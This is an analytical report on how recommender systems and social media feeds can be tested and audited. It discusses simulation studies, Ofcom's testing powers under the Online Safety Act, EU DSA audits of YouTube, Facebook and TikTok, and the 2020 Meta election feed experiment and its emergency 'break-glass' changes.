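Leaving out a user's friends has already caused problems in WW. Alshahwan and colleagues explain that cloning a test user and repeating its actions may not reproduce a crash, because the crash may depend on the state of the user's friends. Tests of feeds probably have the same problem. If a regulator loaded Marta's complete history into a test environment but left out the people she follows, the software would have a record of her tastes but very little content to show her.

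The retraining row is the least certain. Facebook's developers keep changing the code that WW runs on, so WW is not a frozen copy. But the company separates bots' activity from real users' data, and it would be strange to train a live ranking model on bots, so the bots most likely never influence the model that ranks their posts. This hardly matters in a test that lasts an afternoon, but an auditor testing what a recommender does to a community over a year would miss much of what they wanted to see.

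The wrong settings alone can ruin a test. For example, X's 2025 code would give every post the same score if run with its default ranking weights, which are all zero. There may also be no single correct set of values to copy, because settings can differ between groups of users.

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by comparing two versions of a recommender inside the same copy. Both versions then have the same bots and the same shortage of videos, so the measured difference between them may have the right direction even if its size is wrong. This fails when the difference depends on something the copy lacks. If bots never quarrel in the replies, giving replies less weight will change almost nothing in the copy, although it might reduce quarrels considerably on the live service.

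### Isolating one mechanism

Researchers who build their own simulation, like the one behind the "amplification paradox" in the YouTube debate, control it completely. They also know exactly what every simulated user likes, which no company knows about its real users.

In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) used this control to test whether recommenders that predict ratings well in stored data also do well with users who keep responding to them. They ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. Developers usually judge a new recommender on stored data because trying it on real users is expensive.

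Most of the environments had 1,000 users and 1,700 items. In the two that are easiest to follow, each item belongs to a topic, and each user starts with a randomly chosen liking for every topic. In one of them, tastes never change. In the other, every recommendation shifts them a little. If the system recommends an item on topic *k*, and there are *K* topics in all, the user's liking *π* changes like this:

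*π*(*k*) → *π*(*k*) + *a*

*π*(any other topic) → *π*(that topic) − *a* ÷ (*K* − 1)

With 11 topics and *a* = 0.1, for instance, one bicycle-repair video raises a user's liking for bicycle repair by 0.1 and lowers their liking for each of the other ten topics by 0.01. Users also get bored and give lower ratings when they have recently seen too much of one topic.

Each recommender started with 100,000 ratings. The team then repeatedly sampled 200 users, gave them recommendations, collected their ratings and retrained the recommender on everything so far. One of the eleven recommenders gave everyone the items with the highest average rating. When users' tastes were fixed, it did no better than choosing at random, because no topic was more popular than another. It did much better when tastes could change, because recommending certain topics made them popular. By the end, users' average liking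 for two of the topics had risen from about 3 to more than 4.5 on a five-point scale.

On a live service, that success would look just like good prediction. Krauth's team could tell the two apart because they ran the same users, items and starting ratings with the changes in taste switched off, which nobody can do with real people. They had written the effect into the simulation, drawing on earlier research, so the result doesn't show how strongly real tastes respond. It does show that auditors can't tell from high ratings alone whether a recommender has learned what people like or changed it.

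Retraining made a large difference too. A recommender called AutoRec barely beat random choice at first, but it quickly caught up with the best recommenders once it had trained on responses to its own recommendations. A test without retraining would have shown only its poor early performance.

### What the simulated user chooses

Every simulation of this kind needs a choice model, a rule for what a user picks from a list of recommendations. *From Monolith to Mosaic* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) tested 14 of these rules against real behaviour. It took 2,461 people who had rated films on the website MovieLens from 2008 to 2010, used the first year to set up the simulation, and simulated the other two in monthly rounds. Five recommenders each offered ten films a month, and the choice model determined which ones the simulated person watched.

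Some models always took the top two films and some took two at random. In others, the chance of picking a film fell with its place in the list:

P(pick the film at rank *i*) = *e*^(−*αi*)

The top three films have chances of 55%, 30% and 17% with *α* = 0.6, and 25%, 6% and 1.5% with *α* = 1.4.

At the end of the simulation, Ungruh's team compared the mix of genres in each simulated person's history with the real person's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average score moved by 0.026 to 0.038 when they changed the choice model and kept the same recommender, but by only 0.008 to 0.023 when they changed the recommender and kept the same choice model. The assumption about users therefore affected the score more than the recommender did, even though the simulation was supposed to study the recommender.

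The model with *α* = 1.4 was the best match more often than any other, but never for more than 25.8% of users. Ungruh and colleagues then gave each simulated user the model that had fitted that user best. This raised the score slightly with most recommenders, for example from 0.873 to 0.875. The gain slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the team chose the models using the same two years that it then simulated.

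The winning model also may not describe how people choose. By its formula, it picks about one film every three months, while the real users rated about two a month. The team compared histories that include the year before the simulation. That year is the same for the real and the simulated person, so a simulated person who watches almost nothing stays close to the original. When recommendations were random, models that picked by rank scored lower the more films they picked. A stricter measure checked whether a simulated person picked at least one film that the real one rated that month. Even the best combination did so only 4.2% of the time.

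A choice model that fits today may also stop fitting later. In *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (2025), Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera simulated 1,262 music listeners who were 12 to 25 years old at the start. They fitted a model to each listener over six months, based on how often and how recently the person had played each genre, and then ran the simulation for four more years.

For the 13-year-olds, the match between the genres of real and simulated listening fell from 0.684 in the first month to 0.578 after a year and 0.497 by the age of 17. Alternative music fell from 17.1% of the artists they actually discovered at the beginning to 12.9% at the end, but its share in the simulation hardly moved, from 21.1% to 21.6%. The match declined at every age studied, and fastest in the first two years, although the researchers had expected children to be especially hard to simulate. Artificial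 users therefore go out of date, as models and videos do, and a company that fitted its bots to real people would have to keep refitting them.

### Comparing designs under equal conditions

In a simulation, researchers can start two recommenders from identical conditions as often as they like. In all six of Krauth's environments, recommenders that predicted stored ratings better also tended to earn higher ratings from simulated users, so the developers' shortcut has some merit. But past a certain point, better predictions raised simulated users' ratings very little.

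How the recommenders ranked also depended on how much data they started with. Bayes MF was among the best when it started with 100,000 ratings, but with only 1,000 it ended up behind SGD MF, a similar recommender. A company that compared the two on a small test population could easily pick the wrong one for its full service.

Krauth and colleagues argue that a recommender's success in a simulation doesn't justify claiming success in the real world, but that failure is strong evidence against it. This seems right for the general-purpose systems they studied, which should handle a simple world if they can handle a complicated one. The argument is less convincing for a feed like TikTok's, which relies on signals such as watch time. A simple simulation may leave those signals out, and the feed could fail for that reason alone.

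Researchers can now use language models to compare designs for a whole social network. Tangermann (2025) reports in *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot* that Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam filled a simulated platform with users run by GPT-4o. They tried six changes meant to reduce polarisation, including a chronological feed, a boost for diverse viewpoints and hidden follower counts, but none worked well. The chronological feed spread attention more evenly but brought extreme content to the top.

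Larooij and Törnberg could give each design the same kind of population, which no company could do with real people. But they relied on one language model to simulate how people behave, and Törnberg accepts that this introduces biases. In the 2024 experiment on X, the chronological feed was the less toxic one. That doesn't contradict the simulation, because toxic posts are not the same as extreme ones. But it means a company considering a switch to a chronological feed would have to test it on its own service before relying on the simulated result.

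## Tests that British and European law can require

Regulators can order tests of the kind Meta can run in its simulation, but outside researchers can't. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can require a company to test its recommender and report the results. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes the largest platforms pay for an independent audit every year, and the auditors may test the recommender during the audit.

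British and European law both offer better access than sock-puppet audits do, but there is little public evidence that anyone has used it to test a feed in depth. In May 2026 Ofcom was still considering whether to use its testing power. The first European auditors mostly checked documents and settings, according to their published reports.

### How Ofcom can order a test

Section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom require a company, by notice, to provide information Ofcom needs for its online-safety work. This covers information the company already holds, and Ofcom can also make it "obtain or generate" information that does not exist yet. Ofcom can require the company to let an authorised person watch remotely, in real time, while an algorithm operates or a test runs. Any demand must be proportionate to how Ofcom will use the information.

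The section does not explicitly give Ofcom the power to order a test. Ofcom infers that power in its *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) from the rule on remote viewing, which mentions a test "of a kind required by a notice". That reading seems right, since those words would otherwise refer to nothing.

The guidance isn't binding, but it describes how Ofcom expects a test to go. Suppose Ofcom wants to know how often YouTube recommends dieting videos to 13-year-olds:

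1. Ofcom sends YouTube a draft notice with the purpose and parameters of the test, and YouTube comments on whether they are clear and practical.
2. The final notice specifies the data. Ofcom can supply a dataset itself or describe one for YouTube to assemble, such as a representative sample of 13-year-old users.
3. YouTube's employees run the test, normally in a test environment. In a serious or complex case, Ofcom may watch by screen sharing after giving at least seven days' notice.
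4. YouTube sends Ofcom the results in the form the notice specifies, usually totals, averages or percentages.

The second step could fix the main weakness of sock-puppet audits, because YouTube could build the dataset from real 13-year-olds' interaction histories.

A company commits a criminal offence if it knowingly or recklessly gives Ofcom materially false information in response to a request. Ofcom can also make the company name a senior manager as responsible for the response. If the company commits the offence, that manager also commits one by having failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

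### What Ofcom's preferred kind of test would miss

Ofcom expects to use a company's test environment wherever one exists, with rare exceptions, mainly because a test on the live service's servers could affect users, for instance by slowing the service down. But a test environment may lack current videos, real users' reactions and the live settings, as Meta's simulation does.

The concern about users is strong when a test changes what real people see, but much weaker when it only adds test accounts. Universities run hundreds of such accounts on TikTok and X without noticeably slowing either. Asking for a test on the live servers would also not guarantee realistic results, because Ofcom's guidance allows such a test to use data from outside the service. A notice would need to specify the model, the videos and the settings as well as the servers.

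The company's own staff run the test because Ofcom only has the power to watch, not to operate the service or change anything in it. This limit protects the company's security and its users. But someone watching a shared screen can't see how engineers prepared the copy. The engineers might have loaded last month's model by mistake, or left on a safety filter that is off for some real users. Ofcom can reduce this risk by using the same section 100 power to demand a record of the model version and settings in both the copy and the live service. The test would still give only black-box access, but Ofcom could combine the results with information that outside auditors never get.

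Ofcom usually discusses the parameters beforehand so that the company understands them. This is sensible, because an outsider who doesn't know how a recommender works can easily ask for a useless test. But the company also learns what to prepare for. If it knows Ofcom will test dieting videos, it could tighten its filters for those and leave its self-harm filters unchanged. The test result would then be accurate for dieting videos but a poor guide to the rest of the feed.

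Ofcom can limit what a company learns about a test in advance. It can skip the draft notice in enforcement cases, particularly if it fears that the company will destroy documents. It may also protect a dataset with a password to keep the test credible. To test a feed, it could agree on the method in advance and reveal the viewing histories only when the test begins.

Ofcom asks for aggregate results mainly to protect privacy, since it rarely needs to know what a named person watched. But averages can hide a badly affected minority. Suppose a company runs 10,000 test accounts, shows each one 1,000 videos and reports that 0.1% of the videos were harmful. That could mean every account received one harmful video, or that ten accounts received only harmful videos and the rest received none. Ofcom could distinguish these cases without personal data by asking how many accounts received more than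 10, 50 or 100 harmful videos.

Ofcom does not expect to require open-ended or continuous tests, because it limits each test to what is necessary and proportionate. A single test can't detect changes the company makes afterwards, but Ofcom may order a repeat, for example to check whether a company has fixed a problem. Mosnar and colleagues wanted regulators to have this kind of rerun after their TikTok audit. Ofcom could separate the effect of a fix from the effect of new videos by having the company run the old and new versions of the recommender on the same videos.

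### Has Ofcom used the power?

Ofcom revised its guidance in December 2025. Its *Statement* (2024), updated on the day of the revision, lists changes on only two subjects, both about investigations into a child's death. It mentions no change to the approach to testing.

Ofcom can require a service to report what a child who has died saw, how the algorithm came to show it to them, and whether they paused on it or shared it. Since 30 September 2025, Ofcom has also had to order relevant services to preserve data once a coroner has given it certain information about the death. The resulting record is an observation of one child's real feed.

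Ofcom's dispute with the large platforms over children's feeds is the best evidence on whether it has ordered a test. In March 2026 Ofcom demanded that the platforms stop recommending harmful content to children. TikTok and YouTube replied that their feeds were already safe and promised no significant changes. *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026), which Ofcom published that May, gives survey results that suggest otherwise. In late 2025, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had come across harmful content in the previous four weeks. Asked about one such occasion, 35% said they had been scrolling through their feed.

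A test could settle the argument, but a survey can't, because it relies on children's memories and doesn't show what the recommender did. By then Ofcom had sent Meta, TikTok and YouTube legally binding questions about recommender systems and content moderation, and was reading the answers. It described remote viewing and testing as "novel powers" and was still "examining the scope" to use them.

Later sources do not mention a test either. La Télé's *Londres ouvre une enquête sur TikTok pour protection des enfants* (2026) reports that Ofcom opened an investigation into TikTok on 16 July, focusing on how TikTok infers users' ages from their behaviour and other data. The law firm Reed Smith's log of Ofcom's actions, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, lists no required test or remote viewing between late August and the end of October 2026. Ofcom may have ordered a test without announcing it, so the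 lack of any mention is only moderate evidence that it hasn't.

Ofcom also studies live services without using section 100. Its *Transparency notice* (2025) explains that the regulator or its contractors sometimes open accounts under "fictional personas" on services including TikTok, YouTube and X, and mimic users' behaviour. A later version of the notice says that an outside agency set up child accounts on app stores in the winter of 2025–26. Accounts like these could help Ofcom check a company's test. If personas on the live service received far more harmful videos than similar accounts in the test environment, Ofcom would have reason to ask how the test environment differed from the live service.

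A recent Ofcom study found that 20.3% of searches for pornography on search engines and AI services returned links to sites that appeared to have neither age checks nor a block on British users. But Reed Smith notes that the study used developer interfaces instead of the consumer products, so it did not directly measure what children see.

### Europe's yearly audits

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, who judges whether it has met each of its duties under the Act. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* sets out the rules for these audits.

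The regulation defines a test as a method "consisting in measurements, experiments or other checks, including checks of algorithmic systems". This definition is broad enough to cover both running 1,000 accounts for a month and opening a menu to confirm that it contains a certain button.

An auditor must always test the company's internal controls, which are the procedures it uses to comply with the law, and analyse the company's information about each duty. But the auditor need not test whether the company fulfils the duty unless they have reasonable doubts or consider such a test necessary. An auditor could therefore test a company's process for reviewing its recommender's feed without testing the feed itself.

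The preamble is more demanding and calls for tests of algorithmic systems. It suggests using simulated environments or the live system, including by scraping and by deliberately trying to make the system fail. A preamble helps lawyers interpret a regulation but does not create duties by itself, so auditors still have considerable freedom.

The regulation requires the company to give the auditor all the data needed for the audit, including personal data, and access to its computer systems, test environments, staff and premises. The company must not influence the auditor's choice of tests.

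The European Commission's definition of a "misstatement" includes errors and omissions, intentional or not, in the test environment a company provides. Auditors have to estimate the risk of missing them and choose methods that reduce it. For example, if a company's copy of its feed left out livestreams that mattered to the duty under audit, the omission would be a misstatement, as a false figure in a document would be. Ofcom's guidance has no comparable rule for test environments, though Ofcom could use a notice to ask about known differences between the test environment and the live service.

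Auditors must reach a "high but not absolute" level of confidence about the whole period since the last audit, and their choice of samples must take account of changes to the service during that time. A single check fits these rules poorly. The first audits covered about 300 days. If a feed control had stopped working for 30 consecutive days, an auditor who tested it on one random day would have had a 10% chance of noticing. Testing on four random days would have raised the chance to about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), and testing every 30 days would have been certain to catch the fault.

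### What the first auditors checked

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first public audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three services, and KPMG audited TikTok.

The firms followed an international standard, ISAE 3000, whose methods come from financial auditing. Auditors inspect documents or samples of code, watch staff follow a procedure, interview people, confirm facts with third parties and repeat procedures themselves. These methods work well for processes such as approvals in an accounts department, which will probably run the same way next week unless somebody changes them, but a recommender can behave differently by then because it has retrained on new data.

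Solarova and colleagues compared the reports on three duties:

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Confirmed that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the period |
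| Show no adverts based on profiling to users known to be minors | Stated that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", giving no figures | Accepted the age that users had stated; Meta showed no adverts to users it identified as minors | Left the methods for determining age unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
| Do not target adverts using sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on contracts making advertisers responsible for their data | Tested that the system blocked adverts with forbidden keywords |

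The first row shows how differently auditors can interpret the same duty. EY ran a small black-box test on YouTube, but for Facebook and Instagram it reported only that the controls existed. KPMG asked the hardest question, whether TikTok's controls had kept working as the recommender changed, and said it couldn't answer.

TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, while the other services received positive ones on weaker or unexplained evidence. Someone who reads only the verdicts could conclude that TikTok's controls were worse, when its auditor may have been more careful. Failing to establish that a control worked all year is also different from finding evidence that it failed.

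The public reports omit confidential annexes, so EY may have calculated an unpublished accuracy figure for YouTube. The study also covers only three duties in the first round of audits, and auditors may have improved their methods since. Its authors work at KInIT, which ran the repeated TikTok audit and develops the sock-puppet audits they recommend as a supplement. They acknowledge that sock-puppet audits are hard to repeat and often use unrealistic accounts.

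Calling the inability of traditional audits to follow change over time a "categorical inadequacy" goes too far. An auditor could repeat the same check every month, and the regulation explicitly suggests experiments on live systems. The problem seems to be more what auditors choose to do than what the law lets them do. They have little incentive to choose more demanding tests if those tests are expensive and more likely to lead to a negative conclusion about the company paying them.

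Auditors should also be wary of relying on what a company's own systems report. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok's explanations of why it had recommended a video. For accounts that had never posted a comment, 34% of videos came with the explanation "You commented on similar videos". Researchers found these false explanations by using a test account with a known history. An auditor who checked only that TikTok displayed explanations would have missed them.

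### Testing which adverts TikTok shows to minors

In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, a second team from KInIT (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) tested compliance with the duty in the middle row of the table by observing whether TikTok matched adverts to minors' interests. They paired accounts registered as 16 or 17 years old with accounts registered as 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender, German location and interest, which was beauty, fitness or gaming. The team dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its software labelled those videos poorly.

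Each account spent a day searching for and watching videos on its topic. Then, for ten days in December 2025, both accounts in a pair browsed TikTok's website at the same time for an hour a day. A language model read each video's description. If the video matched the account's interest, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the account skipped it. The six accounts saw 7,095 videos.

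A second model examined three frames from each video and sorted commercial content into formal adverts, which TikTok is paid for, and other commercial posts, such as an influencer's paid review of a lipstick. Only formal adverts count as advertising under the DSA. On a sample of 113 videos, the model's labels for the type of content matched those of two human checkers 90% and 88% of the time.

The table shows how many items of each kind matched the account's interest:

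| Interest | Formal adverts, minor | Formal adverts, adult | Other commercial posts, minor | Other commercial posts, adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 1 of 21 | 2 of 6 | 136 of 148 | 154 of 240 |
| Fitness | None shown | 58 of 301 | 40 of 45 | 214 of 233 |
| Gaming | 3 of 7 | 49 of 208 | 41 of 44 | 82 of 93 |

Formal adverts made up about 1% of the minors' videos and 11% of the adults'. The beauty pair was an exception, since the minor got more of them than the adult did. To measure profiling, the team subtracted a baseline:

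profiling effect = share of an account's adverts that match its interest − share of adverts on that topic shown to other accounts of the same age group

For the minor interested in beauty, 91.9% of the other commercial posts were about beauty, compared with 5.6% for the other two minors, a gap of 86 percentage points. The gaps for fitness and gaming were 84 and 93 points. TikTok may lawfully personalise formal adverts to adults, but the gaps for those adverts were only 10 to 16 points.

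Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok obeys the ban on profiling minors for formal adverts, but that minors still receive highly personalised commercial content that falls outside the legal definition. The second finding is much firmer, because the three minors saw only 28 formal adverts in total, too few to rule out profiling. The gaming result is statistically significant by the team's test, but that test is unreliable for such small numbers. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

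TikTok clearly personalised other commercial posts, but it may not have targeted them for being commercial. The accounts liked every beauty or gaming video they could find, so TikTok recommended more of them, and some were commercial. To test whether TikTok targets commercial posts more precisely than ordinary ones, the team would need to compare how often each kind matches an account's interest within the same feed. The distinction matters for deciding what a new law should prohibit, though it may matter little to a 16-year-old watching a stream of unlabelled make-up promotions.

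The study also used only one pair of accounts per interest, with no identical accounts to measure how much recommendations vary by chance. It covered only minors who gave their real age, not those who registered as adults.

Even so, this small audit produced evidence missing from the official reports. EY and KPMG had examined how companies determined age and restricted advertisers. The KInIT team looked at what the accounts received and found that most of the commercial content shown to minors' accounts fell outside the duty the auditors were checking. An official auditor could run the same test with far more accounts and use TikTok's own records to identify paid adverts. It could also be obliged to run its own tests if published audits like this one raise reasonable doubts.

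### The Commission's own powers

The European Commission can examine recommenders itself instead of relying on auditors hired by the companies. Under Article 40 of the DSA, it can make a very large platform explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. Article 69 lets it inspect a company's premises and demand access to, and explanations of, its algorithms and data handling. Article 72 lets it monitor compliance by ordering access to databases and algorithms, and it can use outside experts to help. These powers go well beyond black-box access and could support tests on a live service, a frozen copy or both.

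In January 2025 the Commission used its investigative powers to demand internal documents about X's recommender. It also ordered X to preserve documents about changes to its algorithms until the end of the year. Such an order can help investigators tell whether the recommender changed when the feed did, which has been a problem in almost every repeated audit. With a dated record of the company's modifications, they can compare the timing, but they would still need a test to measure what each modification did.

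### How the British and European tests compare

The table compares a test under section 100 with the yearly European audit:

| | Ofcom's test | Yearly EU audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs it | Ofcom, usually after discussion with the company | An auditor whom the company selects and pays |
| Who runs it | The company's staff, sometimes with Ofcom watching | The auditor, with help from the company's staff |
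| On which system | Normally a test environment; the live servers in exceptional cases | The auditor's choice of test environment, live system or both |
| How often | When Ofcom orders it; repeats are possible | An audit at least yearly, though not necessarily with a test of the feed |
| Who sees the results | Ofcom, usually in aggregate | The company, the Commission and the national regulator; the public gets a version without confidential details |

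Ofcom has an advantage over European auditors because it chooses what to test. It can focus on one risk, such as dieting videos shown to 13-year-olds, and has no commercial reason to prefer an easy test. A European auditor has to cover dozens of duties for a paying client, and bases its criteria partly on benchmarks that the client provides. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues warn that this could bias the results.

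Once testing begins, the European auditor can do more than Ofcom. It can examine individual records, operate systems with the company's help and compare the test environment with the live service. Ofcom would normally get summary figures from a test that the company's employees ran. This difference could determine whether a test detects rare but severe exposure.

Public reporting is another strength of European law. The DSA requires companies to publish audit reports, which allowed Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues to criticise EY and KPMG, although the reports lack the most useful technical details. Ofcom may cite test results in the documents it publishes, but outsiders can judge a test only if Ofcom also releases the parameters, the date and a description of the system. Without the date and the model version, nobody could tell whether a reassuring result still applied to the feed children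 were using.

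## The 2020 Facebook election experiment, run while the feed was changing

Meta and a group of academics ran several tests with real users on the live service around the 2020 US presidential election. Such tests avoid the artificial users and content that limit simulations such as Facebook's own. In one test, they replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months.

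On Facebook, the chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources, but switching people to it had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had made dozens of emergency changes to the ranked feed during the experiment. The comparison between the two feeds is still sound for those months, but it is a poor guide to what Facebook's ranking does in ordinary times.

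### Three months in chronological order

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report the experiment in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* Meta recruited American adults in August 2020 through survey invitations at the top of their feeds. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the study included more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number of Instagram users. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the control group kept the ranked feed.

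*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the methods and results. Participants were invited to complete five surveys and share data on their activity on the platforms. The researchers weighted the results by traits such as predicted ideology and number of friends to make the volunteers more representative of users in general.

Switching users from the ranked feed to the chronological one reduced the share of content from sources that shared their politics from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side from 20.7% to 18.7%. It raised the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and roughly halved the amount of uncivil content people saw. They also spent much less time on the platform.

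Yet in the surveys, the groups did not differ significantly in turnout, knowledge of the election, polarisation over issues or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the opposing one.

The researchers cautioned that three months may be too short to change political attitudes, and that participants' friends were still using the ranked feed, which could influence what those friends posted and shared. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more broadly that randomised trials work well for outcomes in separate individuals but badly for outcomes that emerge from a whole society, such as polarisation. This experiment could not have shown what would happen if Facebook gave everyone a chronological feed and politicians and publishers adapted their posts to it.

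### Emergency settings during the test

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter to *Science*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a different problem. Guess and colleagues had not reported that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed, meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud after the election.

The public knows little about most of these measures. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes 12 of them from a leaked memo that he co-wrote for the congressional committee investigating the attack on the US Capitol. One reduced a post's distribution according to how likely Facebook's software thought it was to be hate speech or incitement to violence:

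distribution afterwards = distribution before × (1 − *p*)

A post that the software scored as 30% likely to break the rules therefore lost 30% of its distribution. Another measure demoted news publishers with low quality ratings. A third reduced the spread of posts by users who had repeatedly shared content that fact-checkers rated false.

The measure against repeat offenders is a particular problem for the experiment. According to Bagchi and colleagues, the original study counted any post as untrustworthy if it came from a user with two or more reports. Meta was therefore suppressing almost the same category of posts in the ranked feed as the researchers were counting.

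The measures also changed during the experiment. On 30 November Meta withdrew a measure that demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud, and in December it withdrew those against likely hate speech and repeat offenders. It brought them back after the attack on 6 January. The control group therefore saw at least three versions of the ranked feed, one before the emergency measures, one with them and one after Meta withdrew some. In the notation used earlier, *S* changed during the test, which a frozen copy would have prevented.

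### How much of the difference the measures explain

Bagchi and colleagues used a Meta data set of links shared on Facebook at least 100 times to count weekly views of news from more than a thousand outlets over about a year. They classed an outlet as untrustworthy if Media Bias/Fact Check rated its factual reporting as mixed, low or very low. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the untrustworthy fraction of news views was about 24% lower than in the rest of the study period (a relative fall, as from 10% to 7.6%). Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

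In the original experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues think the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of that gap.

By a rough calculation, the ranked feed's fraction would have been about 32% below the chronological feed's without the measures, instead of 41%. This assumes that the measures cut the ranked feed's fraction by 24% from 3 November onwards and did not affect the chronological feed. They were then active for 51 of the experiment's 91 days, so the average cut was about 13%. With the chronological feed's fraction set at 100, removing that cut raises the ranked feed's from 59 to about 68. Even if the cut had applied on all 91 days, the ranked feed's fraction without it would have been 22% below the chronological feed's.

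On these assumptions, the measures exaggerated the ranked feed's advantage but did not create it. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and the measures may have affected the chronological feed too.

The 24% is also uncertain because it comes from comparing two periods without a control group, so anything else that changed after the election could have contributed. For example, people may have turned to mainstream outlets for the results, which would make the measures look more effective than they were. Bagchi and colleagues mention the opposite possibility, that a surge in false claims after the election hid part of the measures' effect. The dates don't fit perfectly either, since Meta withdrew several of the known measures in December but exposure stayed lower until March. Perhaps some of the 51 measures that Jackson could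 not describe were responsible.

Researchers with access to the experiment's data could get a better estimate by comparing the two feeds separately for the 40 days before 3 November and the 51 days after. The random assignment holds in both periods, so a much larger gap between the feeds after 3 November would be good evidence that the measures, or something else about those weeks, had widened it.

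### What the original researchers and Meta replied

Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the original researchers stood by their conclusions in their replies, but agreed that readers should not apply the results to algorithms used at other times. They said the comparison was with the ranking Facebook used "at the time of the study", and that they had already warned in their paper that a different ranking might give different results.

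Meta said it had been forthcoming about the measures. Michael Wagner, a professor whom the project appointed as an independent observer, said Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. *Science*'s editor, Holden Thorp, decided the paper needed no correction. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* quotes him as saying he still wanted people who cited it before the 2024 election to know about the concerns.

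The two teams disagree less about the data than about what the paper led readers to believe. The paper suggested that social media algorithms "may not be the root cause" of trends such as rising polarisation. That claim covers algorithms in general, and the researchers' reply is much narrower.

Bagchi and colleagues also point out that researchers register their plans before an experiment, while companies don't have to register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew the plan could improve its feed during the experiment. They offer no evidence that Meta did this, and in November 2020 the company had an obvious reason to act that was unrelated to the study. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company had changed its feed because of a study or for some other reason.

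### Which conclusions survive

Both groups used Facebook during the same weeks, and users were randomly assigned to a feed. The emergency measures therefore don't undermine the finding that, in those months, people with the chronological feed saw more untrustworthy content than people with the ranked feed. But they weaken the claim that Facebook's ranking normally keeps out that much of it.

The result on attitudes holds with the same limitation. It is weaker evidence about the ordinary ranked feed because the measures held back some of the posts that critics suspect of polarising people. The ranked and chronological feeds may therefore have differed less than usual in the content that mattered most for attitudes. But the chronological feed still had far less uncivil content, and attitudes did not change.

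### Three experiments without the platforms' help

Since then, independent teams have experimented on real users' feeds without the companies' cooperation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use one of X's two feeds (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024) and Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) had volunteers install browser extensions that rearranged posts before they appeared on screen.

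| Experiment | Service and date | Change to the feed | People analysed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, summer 2023 | Assigned people to the algorithmic or the chronological feed | 4,965 | About 7 weeks |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, summer 2024 | Moved hostile political posts down, or added more of them | 1,256 | 10 days, the first 3 without changes |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit, September 2024 to February 2025 | Applied one of five new rankings | 9,386 | 6 months |

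Gauthier's experiment on X suggests that the 2020 study may have tested the wrong change, since it moved people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one. On X, moving people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed shifted their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Moving people the other way had almost no effect (0.02 standard deviations), even though about three-quarters of the participants had started on the algorithmic feed.

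The researchers think the reason is whom people follow. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would still reach them if they later returned to the chronological feed. The 2020 experiment only switched the algorithm off, for people who might have been following its suggestions for years. It could therefore have missed an effect the algorithm had already had.

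This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the most cited 2020 result. On X, neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation, so there was no asymmetry in that outcome to explain. The people who started on the chronological feed had also chosen it, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

The findings about what the feeds contained are more reliable. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in participants' algorithmic feeds than in their chronological ones. This is close to the 23% increase in right-leaning posts measured with artificial accounts on X a year later.

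### Testing a kind of content instead of a company's feed

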